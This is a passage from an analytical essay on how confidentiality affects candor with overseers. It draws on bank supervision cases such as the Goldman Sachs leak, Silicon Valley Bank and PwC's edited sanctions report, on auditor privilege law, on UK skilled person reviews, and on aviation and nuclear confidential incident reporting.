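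The agencies also wrote that the statement creates no enforceable rights. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts the statement with the rule that gives banks 36 hours to report serious incidents to their regulators, and calls the agencies' promise "a memo nobody can enforce". The comparison is fair, although a bank's 36 hours also start only when the bank determines that it has had a reportable incident, so both sides have some room to delay. But only the regulator can penalize the other side for taking too long to decide.

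An enforceable duty would probably need legislation, or at least a formal rule, and it might make the agencies send more false alarms. Neither seems a strong reason against it, since regulators accept both when they impose the 36-hour rule on banks.

### The examiner's friend at Goldman Sachs

Leaks by insiders are usually smaller than hacks but more targeted. In July 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for a team that advised banks. Goldman let him work for a bank he had helped to supervise, although he was still barred from doing so. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, gave him confidential supervisory documents, and Bansal passed information from them to Goldman colleagues advising that bank.

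Goldman discovered this in the autumn of 2014, reported it to regulators, and dismissed Bansal and a more senior banker. New York State's financial regulator fined the firm $50 million in October 2015, and Goldman agreed not to take on certain new consulting work in the state for three years. The Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million in August 2016, after finding that Goldman staff had been using confidential supervisory information in pitches to clients since at least 2012. Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of government property and received probation.

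The penalties made it expensive to receive leaked information, but they did less for the bank whose information was leaked. That bank had no choice about dealing with the New York Fed, and the fines went to the state and federal governments. The leak also shows that secrecy can fail without the public finding out. Depositors learned nothing, but the bank's own adviser learned what examiners thought of the bank, which could have given the adviser an advantage in dealing with it.

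There is no public record of whether the bank became more guarded afterwards. It might have, but a bank can do little about one dishonest official and may reasonably regard the case as bad luck. The OCC breach was different because every national bank could see that the weakness was in the agency's systems and that its own information might be exposed next.

### Silicon Valley Bank's file

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It also released the bank's supervisory letters and ratings, which it could publish because it owned them.

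The documents showed that examiners had known about many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021 examiners had criticized its planning for a cash shortage. In August 2022 they judged its governance and controls deficient, and Federal Reserve staff began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to make the bank improve. They had not delivered the memorandum by March. They also planned to downgrade the bank for its exposure to rising interest rates, but it failed before they did.

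Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. Examiners therefore needed someone willing to act on what was already in the file more than they needed further admissions from the bank. The OCC had handled JPMorgan's breaches of its risk limits in much the same way.

The bank was not entirely open either. In 2022, when its model showed too much interest-rate risk, it changed its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. This lowered the reported risk but not the actual risk, and would have misled a supervisor who relied on the reported figure. But the bank had exceeded its long-term limits on this risk on and off since 2017, so there were earlier warnings.

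Publication of this kind probably doesn't make other banks much less candid, at least while they expect to survive. As Judge Weinstein pointed out about Franklin National, a closed bank has no depositors left to frighten. The prospect of publication would deter a banker from mentioning a problem today only if the banker expected the bank to fail and the failure to be important enough for the Federal Reserve to open the file.

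The people who run a bank can still be sued after it fails, though. The FDIC sued former officers and directors of Silicon Valley Bank in January 2025. An executive at a bank close to failing may therefore hesitate to put an admission in writing, whether or not the supervisor intends to publish it. Publication adds to the legal risk because it helps potential plaintiffs find evidence.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, and it chose which letters to release. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected later in 2023 that a single board member had produced the review, and she called for an independent one. An agency that is free to choose might publish a file only when the bank looks worse than the supervisor. The Silicon Valley Bank file made both look bad, but no rule requires the next one to be published.

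### Letting banks do the sharing

Banks have complained for years about the opposite problem, that they can't show their own supervisory records to people who have a good reason to see them. The FDIC proposed in June 2026 to relax its rules, and the OCC followed in August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) sets out the terms, which differ in several places:

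| Who could receive the information without prior approval | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates (companies in the same group) | Yes, with no confidentiality agreement | The same |
| Service providers | With a confidentiality agreement | Only if incorporated in the US, and only if they accept OCC examination and enforcement |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three in five years, with no limit once the banks have signed a merger agreement | No more than two per deal |
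| Candidates for senior executive jobs | After a job offer | One candidate at a time per job, with the board's approval |
| Trade associations | Not on the list | For anonymized statistics or lobbying, over at most three months |

The change is larger at the FDIC, whose current rule is stricter. Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026) notes that the proposal would let a bank show its records to its outside lawyers and auditors without asking first, which other regulators have long allowed.

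The case for sharing with merger partners is the clearest. A buyer that doesn't know about a bank's MRAs may agree on a price and then find that regulators won't approve the deal, or that fixing the problems will cost far more than it expected. If both sides can see the findings early, they can call off the deal or adjust the price. The OCC also argues that the present restrictions make it harder for banks to do ordinary business. In ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026), Comptroller Jonathan Gould adds that people need to understand bank supervision to have confidence in it. This supports releasing old records more than sharing with merger partners, since the public would learn nothing from private sharing.

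One argument against looser disclosure rules is that more copies mean more leaks. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* gives the example of a possible merger partner that uses what it learns to profit from an unrelated transaction. The OCC might then ask whether the bank had proper controls, so a bank would need to be more careful under the looser rule than under the old one. The industry's position also involves some tension, because banks want fewer copies of their records at the agencies and more at their business partners. They could answer that a leaked network diagram is more dangerous than a leaked rating, and that they can choose their partners.

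Sharing with buyers might also affect candor, though neither law firm raises this. Suppose the owners of the imaginary bank hope to sell it, and a buyer who sees the MRA about appraisals would pay $30 million less. The head of lending's remark about the unsampled portfolio could then cost the owners money even if the public never hears of it. The owners could not easily refuse to show the file, since a buyer who knows that sharing is allowed would wonder what they are hiding. Prescott's argument about published ratings applies here on a smaller scale. The effect is probably modest, because a competent buyer would examine the loans anyway and most banks are not for sale in most years.

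The OCC has tried to limit this. The merger partner must negotiate in good faith, waive any claims against the agency, and agree not to mention the information in the merger contract. But the conditions for service providers may be too strict and make some sharing harder, although the OCC meant the rule to make sharing easier. Simpson Thacher expects that law firms, consultants and auditors will object to coming under the OCC's enforcement powers, and that banks will find it harder to hire them.

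### Old records and criminal penalties

The OCC and the FDIC both propose to loosen secrecy after 25 years. The OCC would release old supervisory records in response to FOIA requests, while the FDIC would generally let banks disclose them. An OCC examination report from 2026 would become available in 2051. Disclosure after so long should barely reduce candor and would help historians such as Vanatta a good deal, but it would come far too late to help investors and depositors.

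The OCC would also delete the suggestion in its current rule that unauthorized disclosure may be a crime under 18 U.S.C. 641, the statute on theft of government property. It would expect to refer such cases to prosecutors only in extraordinary circumstances. The change follows a 2025 executive order against criminalizing regulatory offenses, and the OCC acknowledges that the threat of prosecution has discouraged legitimate sharing.

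Deleting the warning from the OCC's rule doesn't repeal the statute, and the agency could still impose civil penalties. Prosecutors charged Bansal and Gross with the same offense, and could do so again if another official passed documents to a friend. But the warning protects banks as well as restricting them, because it also covers people who wrongly obtain a bank's secrets. The OCC could have kept it for deliberate leaks and dropped it for mistakes made in good faith.

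Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. Comments on both closed on October 5, after the FDIC extended its original deadline of August 31, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Until the agencies finish, a national bank that wants to show its examination report to a merger partner still has to ask the OCC.

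## What protects what a firm tells a private auditor?

A firm that confides in a private auditor relies mostly on a contract, which binds only those who signed it. Federal courts recognize no accountant-client privilege, and no American statute protects auditors' files the way the law protects confidential supervisory information. Lawmakers have instead strengthened financial audits by punishing people who lie to the auditor. When a firm hires a consultant for some other kind of review, usually no law gives the consultant's files that protection or punishes people who lie to the consultant.

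### What a contract can do

A contract between a firm and its auditor can settle most practical questions. It can list the records, systems and staff that the auditor may see, and for how long. It can require the auditor to read sensitive files on the firm's own computers, as bank examiners now sometimes do, and to keep them confidential after the job ends. It can also set who may publish the findings and whether the firm sees a draft first. If the auditor breaks the contract, the firm can sue for damages or ask a judge to stop a disclosure. Reporters can't use the Freedom of Information Act to request files from a private auditor, as they can from a government agency, because the act doesn't apply to private firms.

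A contract gives a firm little protection against someone with a legal right to the auditor's files. A court can order the auditor to produce them whatever the auditor promised, and the firm and the auditor can't create a privilege by contract. They also can't make it a crime to lie to the auditor. Unless a statute makes it a crime or the lie is part of a fraud, lying is only a breach of contract. The auditor can resign or sue, but few auditors want to sue a client, and they would struggle to prove what the lie had cost them.

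### The tax papers at Amerada Hess

The leading American case began in 1975, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) started a routine audit of the oil company Amerada Hess. It found $7,830 in questionable payments from a "special disbursement account" and opened a criminal investigation. It then issued a summons ordering the company's auditor, Arthur Young, to hand over all its files on Amerada. Amerada told Arthur Young not to comply, and the IRS went to court.

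The dispute was over the "tax accrual workpapers". A company sets money aside for the extra tax it would owe if the IRS rejected some of the positions in its tax return. To check that reserve, the auditor asks managers which positions are doubtful, often assumes the worst about those positions, and estimates how much each could cost and how likely that is. The workpapers record this analysis, so they are close to a list of the return's weak points.

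The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the papers were relevant but shielded them from the IRS. It feared that companies would otherwise tell their auditors less, and that investors would then get less reliable accounts. Bank regulators make the same argument for secrecy.

The Supreme Court unanimously refused to shield auditors' tax accrual workpapers from the IRS in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). Chief Justice Burger wrote that companies would talk to their auditors anyway, because they need an unqualified opinion on their accounts. An auditor can't just take management's word that the company's reserve for additional taxes is large enough. If the auditor is convinced that managers are holding back, it must qualify its opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one, and any of these would alarm investors. Burger thought that responsible managers would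 not take that risk to protect a doubtful tax position.

Burger also reasoned that an auditor whose papers were immune would look like the client's advocate, so investors might trust audits less. The SEC or a private plaintiff could already obtain the papers, and he saw no sense in giving the IRS less access. If companies' openness with accountants needed more protection, he said, Congress should provide it.

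Whether a document is protected can depend on who prepared it and why. In the same case, the trial judge protected a committee report prepared under the law firm Milbank in anticipation of litigation, according to the Second Circuit's opinion, published by Justia. The IRS did not appeal that part of the ruling.

It is hard to tell whether Burger was right about how companies behave. By the time of the decision, IRS guidelines already let staff request these papers only in unusual circumstances, with a senior official's approval, and after trying to get the information from the company. Companies therefore had fairly little to fear even after they lost. If they stayed candid, the need for a clean opinion may not have been the reason.

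### When no clean opinion is at stake

The earlier invented example, in which a flaw costs $10 million to fix and $200 million if outsiders hear of it, can be used to test Burger's reasoning. The overseer is now an auditor who has a 20% chance of finding a hidden flaw, and losing the clean opinion would cost the company $300 million. In millions of dollars, hiding the flaw costs an average of 0.2 × (10 + 300) = 62, and disclosing it costs 10 + 200*s*, where *s* is again the chance of a leak. The company therefore does better to disclose if *s* is below 26%, compared with 10% under the regulator's penalty of 140. An auditor with a valuable opinion to withhold could thus get more candor than a regulator with a moderate fine.

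But this assumes that a company caught hiding something loses its clean opinion. In practice, auditors often let a client correct its accounts before they sign. If the company can hide a flaw, fix it only when caught, and still get a clean opinion, it gains nothing by disclosing the flaw, just like the bank that faced no penalty.

The result is the same if the firm doesn't need an opinion at all. A firm that chooses to commission a review can usually end it or keep the report private, so a dissatisfied reviewer can't do it much harm. Most outside evaluations of AI models are closer to this case than to Amerada's, although that could change if a customer or an insurer required a favorable evaluation.

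The argument also works better for tax than for some other subjects, because a company that admits to a doubtful tax position can increase its reserve and keep its clean opinion. A company about to run out of money may lose its clean opinion by admitting it, so the auditor's main threat gives the company a reason to keep quiet.

Even when the law requires an audit, auditors don't receive all the relevant information. Since the mid-1970s, American lawyers have followed a policy, worked out with the accounting profession, of telling their clients' auditors little about how a lawsuit is likely to end. They mainly fear that a frank assessment would reach the opposing party. Auditors accept the lawyers' guarded letters and still give clean opinions, so Burger seems to have overestimated how much auditors insist on hearing. The practice is also some of the better evidence that fear of disclosure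 makes people less candid, at least when they have lawyers to advise them.

### Legal advice shown to an auditor

Suppose the imaginary bank's auditor is checking its loan losses and asks for the lawyer's memo on the stale appraisals. If the bank hands it over, it generally loses the attorney-client privilege. Faegre Drinker's *The DC Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte* explains that this is why court fights over auditors' files tend to be about a different protection, the work-product doctrine. (Under section 1828(x), the bank could give the same memo to its examiners without losing the privilege.)

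The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It is easier to keep than the attorney-client privilege, because a firm usually loses it only by showing the material to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. A general memo on whether the appraisals met federal rules might not qualify. But if shareholders were already threatening to sue and the memo assessed their chances, the bank could probably show it to the auditor and still keep it from the shareholders.

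The main authority is *USA v. Deloitte LLP* (Sentelle, 2010), which arose from a tax dispute between the government and Dow Chemical. The government asked a court to make Dow's auditor, Deloitte, produce two documents from Dow and a third that Deloitte had written during its audit, after a meeting about possible litigation. The D.C. Circuit held that Dow had not given up work-product protection for its own documents by showing them to Deloitte, because an independent auditor was not a likely adversary and Dow could reasonably expect it to keep them confidential. According to McGuireWoods, the court also held that lawyers' thoughts can remain work product when an auditor writes them down. But it sent Deloitte's memo back to the trial judge to decide how much was protected.

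A confidentiality agreement can help a firm keep work-product protection it already has, though it can't create that protection. The agreement helps the firm show that it expected the auditor to keep the material secret.

The trial court had distinguished Dow's position from that of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which lost its protection in 1997 after giving similar material to a Pentagon audit agency. The ruling, reproduced by the Journal of Accountancy (2010), points out that the agency had to check MIT's expenses and could sue to recover overcharges. Deloitte had no such power over Dow. Outside bank supervision, then, a firm may be safer confiding in an overseer that can't punish it:

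| What the firm shows | To a bank examiner | To its financial auditor | To another agency that could sue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's confidential advice | Keeps protection | Usually loses it | Usually loses it |
| Papers prepared for expected litigation | Keeps protection | Usually keeps it | Usually loses it |

Courts disagree about which papers count as work product. A year before the Dow decision, another appeals court took a narrower view in a case about the manufacturer Textron, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. A company deciding what to tell its auditor can't be sure which court would hear a later dispute.

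### Penalties for misleading an auditor

For listed companies, American securities law provides some of what a contract can't. An SEC rule forbids directors and officers to make materially false or misleading statements to the company's auditor, or to leave out facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. It also forbids them, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce or manipulate the auditor. Willfully violating the rule is a crime.

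The rule deals with half-truths better than with silence. If the head of lending at the imaginary bank were an officer, telling the auditor that the sampled loans were typical of all the bank's loans would probably break the rule. Saying nothing about the other loans might not, if nobody had asked.

Auditors must also report some of what they find, and no confidentiality clause overrides this duty. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, an auditor who comes across a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must also report formally to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board fail to deal with it, and the auditor expects to change its opinion or resign as a result. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If the auditor doesn't receive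 proof that the board has done so, it must send the SEC its report by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

Section 10A probably has mixed effects on candor. A manager who has broken the law has more reason to hide it from an auditor who might report it. But the procedure gives the company several chances to correct the problem before the SEC learns of it, so telling the auditor early is much less risky than if auditors had to report every illegal act straight to the government.

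Under section 501 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, a person who knowingly or recklessly gives a company's auditor materially false or misleading information can go to prison for up to two years, whether or not the company is listed. The Act also comes close to requiring directors to volunteer information. If a company is audited, its directors must generally state in their annual report that they know of no relevant information the auditor lacks, and that they have taken the steps they should have taken to find out.

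*Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion piece published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says prosecutors almost never use the offense. It compares the two-year maximum sentence with the seven years available for stealing goods worth more than £200 from a shop, and notes that the SEC regularly brings such cases and wins them. It also objects that prosecutors can't use a person's answer to an auditor's formal request as evidence against that person for any crime except misleading the auditor, which it calls a "get out of jail free" card.

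That last complaint seems mistaken, at least if the aim is candor. The restriction protects a person who admits the truth and leaves a liar open to prosecution, which is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting recommends. But that protection gives people little reason to admit the truth if they don't expect to be prosecuted for lying.

### What PwC took out of its report

These rules about financial audits don't protect a regulator that relies on a consultant's report. In 2007 regulators were looking into whether Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ had moved money through New York for countries under American sanctions. The bank hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to review a year of its dollar payments and present the results to its regulators.

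Many of the payments were illegal, and the bank hid them. Before sending payment messages to New York, its staff in Tokyo followed a manual to remove details that would have identified a sanctioned party. The bank later estimated that between 2002 and 2007 it had cleared about 28,000 payments involving Iran, worth roughly $100 billion.

The fullest public account comes from the New York Department of Financial Services' *Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018). This court pleading gives one side's version, but the bank had already admitted in a 2014 settlement that it misled the department. On May 1, 2008, more than a year into the review, regulators asked the bank whether it removed such details from its messages. A very senior official "emphatically" denied it. Three weeks later, the bank showed PwC the manual for the first time.

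PwC put the instructions into its draft and added its concerns about them. Over the next month, the bank's managers asked it to make changes, and it agreed:

| PwC's draft | The report that regulators received |
|---|---|
| PwC would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions at the start | The instructions did not affect the completeness of the data, and PwC's method was appropriate |
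| An English translation of the instructions, including the phrase "enemy countries" | Deleted |
| "Special instruction", a term that regulators would have recognized | "Written instruction" |
| A warning that some payment messages had not been reviewed | Deleted |
| Advice on what the bank's internal auditors should investigate | Deleted |

The bank's compliance manager said that the exact wording of the instructions "might cause unnecessary concern to the regulators". PwC had also recommended a forensic investigation of the payment system. The bank refused and had its internal auditors look into the matter instead, and the regulators never learned of the recommendation.

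The changes mattered because the New York department used PwC's findings to estimate the total number of illegal payments, as many older messages were no longer available. It fined the bank $250 million in June 2013. Soon afterwards it got evidence of the editing and questioned eight current and former PwC employees under oath. In November 2014 the bank paid another $315 million.

PwC had settled that August for $25 million. Protess reported in *NY regulator announces settlement with PwC* that PwC's regulatory consulting unit also had to turn down certain work for New York banks for two years. The regulator did not accuse PwC of breaking any law. PwC replied that its report was detailed and had "disclosed the relevant facts". The report did identify many illegal transactions, but that doesn't explain why PwC reversed its judgment of its method.

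Deloitte had reached a similar settlement a year earlier. According to Orrick (2013), the department found that Deloitte had removed a recommendation about money laundering from a report on another bank with Iranian clients. Deloitte had also shown the bank confidential information about other Deloitte clients. It paid $10 million and accepted a one-year suspension from consulting for institutions the department regulated.

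The case is a good test of Burger's reasoning, because Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi needed a reassuring report but not an auditor's clean opinion. It kept the manual from PwC for more than a year, as the invented example would lead us to expect. But it eventually showed PwC something that it had just denied to its regulators. The department's pleading doesn't explain why. The bank may have expected to control the final text, in which case it would have risked very little by telling PwC. A private reviewer may hear more than a government examiner for this reason, but the public benefits only if the reviewer can pass the information on.

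New York law already required the bank to report fraud, dishonesty and other misconduct to the department as soon as it discovered them. This rule, which applies to state-licensed banks, is closer to Britain's duty of openness than anything in the federal rules. It covers only misconduct, so a head of lending could still keep quiet about loans that were merely bad. The bank admitted to breaking this rule as well.

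Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank £17.85 million and a sister company £8.925 million (*PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited*, 2017). Neither had told the regulator about New York's second case until it was public, even though the case had implications for the sister company's chair.

After 2013, New York no longer let the bank freely choose its own reviewer. The first settlement required the bank to pay for an independent consultant, Kroll, which the department approved and which reported to it. In November 2017 the bank moved its New York branches from state to federal supervision, and the OCC approved the change in eight days. The department claimed that the bank had in effect fired Kroll the only way it could, by switching regulators. The bank disputed the department's account and sued.

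### Britain's skilled person reviews

Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, either of Britain's main financial regulators can require a firm to commission a report from a private "skilled person", such as an accountant, lawyer or technology specialist. The regulator must nominate or approve the reviewer, unless it makes the appointment itself. The firm and anyone who has provided it with relevant services must give the reviewer all the help reasonably needed. A court can enforce this duty with an injunction.

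When the firm makes the appointment, it signs an ordinary contract with the reviewer, but the regulator dictates the most important terms. FCA's *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, a chapter of the conduct regulator's rulebook, requires the contract to do the following:

- waive any duty of confidentiality that would stop the reviewer from informing the FCA
- require the reviewer to tell the FCA about significant suspected rule breaches, and about doubts that the firm can stay in business
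- let the FCA enforce these terms in court
- prevent the firm and the reviewer from changing them without the FCA's consent

The contract should also let the FCA obtain working papers and any drafts that the firm has seen. If PwC had worked on these terms, a regulator could have asked for its drafts and found the deleted paragraphs within days. The contract would also have required PwC to report its suspicions, whatever the bank wanted in the text.

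The arrangement still keeps what the firm says from the public. Section 348, the secrecy rule that binds the regulators, also binds the reviewer, so the firm doesn't have to rely on a promise of confidentiality. The firm also keeps its legal privilege, so nobody can use the review to make it hand over its lawyers' advice. Lying to the reviewer is probably a crime. A section of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly or recklessly giving false information in response to a requirement under the same part of the Act, although it doesn't specifically mention answers to a skilled person.

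The firm keeps some influence over the reviewer. The FCA sets the scope, but the firm pays and usually makes the appointment. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* shows that firms appointed the reviewer in 26 of that year's 31 reviews, and its *Skilled person reviews* shows that they did so in all eight the following quarter. The report normally reaches the FCA through the firm, which can comment on it in writing first. The FCA says it usually won't need to see the working papers, so a reviewer who softened a report might not be caught.

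However, the reviewer has reason to care about the FCA's opinion as well as the client's. Only 11 companies carried out the 31 reviews, and each needs the FCA's approval to get another. PwC had no comparable reason to please New York's regulator in 2008, because the bank alone had chosen PwC.

Skilled person reviews are also expensive. The 19 completed in 2025/26 cost an average of £2.5 million. The cost might encourage firms to be open, because before ordering a review the FCA considers how cooperative the firm is and how far it trusts the firm to be objective. But a firm that volunteers a problem may get a review because the FCA wants an expert to look into it. The published figures don't show how many reviews began with a firm's own disclosure.

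## Does confidential incident reporting bring more disclosure in aviation and nuclear power?

Confidential reporting probably does bring more disclosure in aviation, at least of ordinary mistakes. In Denmark, the number of incident reports fell by half when the aviation regulator had to release them to the public, then rose sharply when a new law protected the people who filed them. It is much less clear that people became more open about the worst events. In nuclear power, the industry's own safety body says secrecy keeps plants candid, but appeals judges who twice asked for evidence were not satisfied with what they got.

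Outsiders can't count what banks admit to their examiners, but aviation authorities publish how many reports they receive.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines.

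The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. The FAA recognized that pilots would not trust a program run by the agency that could suspend their licenses, so it asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000 can report the mistake to NASA on a form with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may call the pilot with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, sends the strip back to the pilot with a time stamp, and destroys the original report. It keeps no copy of the strip, so it cannot later give the FAA the pilot's name. The FAA's *Aviation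 Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The strip is also the pilot's receipt. The FAA may hear about the altitude error from someone else, such as the controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
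- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

Filing a report therefore has little downside for a pilot and removes most of the penalty if the error comes to light. But the waiver is worth most to pilots who expect to be caught, and those who are sure nobody noticed have little reason to report beyond public spirit.

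The protection also does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

### What two million reports can show

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million. Of the 8,846 reports filed in February 2026, more than half came from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 came from mechanics.

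This shows that a confidential system can attract many reports, but not that confidentiality caused the growth. ASRS has always been confidential, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. Filing also became easier when it moved online, and airlines now send in copies of reports from their internal schemes. The number of reports also depends on air traffic. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded flights.

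NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, and it does not check whether they are true. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, thought that counting incidents was largely a waste of time, according to *Incident reporting and patient safety*. The reports are more useful for explaining why somebody made a mistake. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that can. After one alert about confusing taxiways, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" marking pavement that pilots should not use.

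### Denmark, before and after

Denmark provides a better test, because its rules on secrecy changed twice. In the 1990s Danish pilots could file reports voluntarily, but had no protection from prosecution. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the reports' contents. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, recalls that airlines and other operators complained, and that the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. The number of reports fell by half between 1996 and 1998.

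This is more direct evidence for the secrecy argument than anything available from banking, because publicity seems to have been the main thing that changed. But the evidence covers only one country over two years, and Christensen was an official at the regulator, which wanted a new law.

Parliament passed that law unanimously in 2001. It did three things at once:

- It made reporting mandatory, with a fine for anyone who fails to report.
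- It exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offense to break their confidentiality.
- It barred the authorities from using a report to punish the person who filed it, if that person did so within 72 hours.

The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that an employer may still retrain a controller or take them off duty, as long as the purpose is safety and not punishment.

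| Reports | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic control | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation (aircraft too close together) | 15 in a year | 40–50 in the first year |
| Operational reports, mostly from pilots | Not stated | Up by more than 75% |

The air traffic control figures come from a safety handbook by GAIN Working Group E, and the last row comes from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The jump from 15 to 980 reports, which people who favor confidential reporting often cite, exaggerates the change. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have been about losses of separation, and reports of those roughly tripled. Most of the other 900 or so concerned things that controllers had not been reporting before. The new rules listed many such things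 to report, including equipment failures and departures from procedure.

Tripling is still a large increase, and the number of near-collisions is unlikely to have tripled in one year. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the increase came from confidentiality, because the duty to report, the fines and the immunity were introduced at the same time. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers, let them report electronically and set up a department to tell them what became of their reports. The increase lasted. Christensen counts 20,722 occurrences by March 2007, or about 308 a month.

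### Reports about the worst events

Some of the increase may come from events that were hard to hide anyway. A loss of separation shows up on radar, and two crews and a controller may all know about it. Under the Danish law, a pilot's report doesn't incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports the same event, so each has a reason to report in case the other does. The head of lending at the imaginary bank doesn't have to worry that someone else will report the problem.

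Report counts are also hard to interpret once a scheme is running. Danish reports of private aircraft wrongly entering a runway rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The regulator had run a safety campaign and saw the fall as an improvement. That is plausible, but reports would also have fallen if private pilots had tired of reporting.

The biggest difference from banking is that these schemes mostly protect individuals who admit their own mistakes. A company that finds a defect in its product has to consider shareholders, customers and lawsuits. NASA similarly says that an airline running its own scheme may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes it look bad. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because the organization itself has a reason to withhold information.

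### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body to which every American nuclear operator belongs. INPO evaluates each plant against standards above the legal minimum. It also collects accounts of equipment failures and mistakes, partly from frank interviews with plant employees, and shares the lessons with other plants. It does not make its reports public.

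INPO has no legal power over its members. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes INPO as working through peer pressure and shared experience. Utilities have good reason to press a careless member to improve, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement power. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover after a bad evaluation.

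The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a nuclear plant or shut it down. Under the rules that GAO reviewed, NRC inspectors stationed at a plant had to read the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluation of the plant, but could not keep a copy or base enforcement on it. They also had to check that the utility had separately told the NRC about any significant safety problem INPO had found. A utility could therefore speak to INPO without giving the NRC evidence, but couldn't use INPO's confidentiality to hide a serious problem.

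The regulator's power matters because peer pressure sometimes fails. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

INPO officials told GAO that publishing the evaluations would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. They also argued that a utility worried about public criticism would aim to meet the legal requirements rather than exceed them. This last argument is stronger than its equivalent in banking, because INPO lists the ways a plant falls short of excellence, and a newspaper could easily present a safe plant's shortcomings as dangers.

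If confidentiality led plants to disclose serious problems that inspectors had missed, the inspectors should sometimes have learned of one from INPO's evaluations, but NRC staff could not name a case. They told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors already knew about the significant problems. However, INPO may have kept the most sensitive details out of reports that it knew inspectors would read. The NRC also had a reason to play down what it learned from INPO, because Congress suspected it of relying on INPO.

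### Critical Mass v. NRC

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on incidents at nuclear plants. INPO had given the NRC copies on condition that it not release them. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers confidential commercial information. (Exemption 8, which protects bank examination reports, doesn't apply to power plants.)

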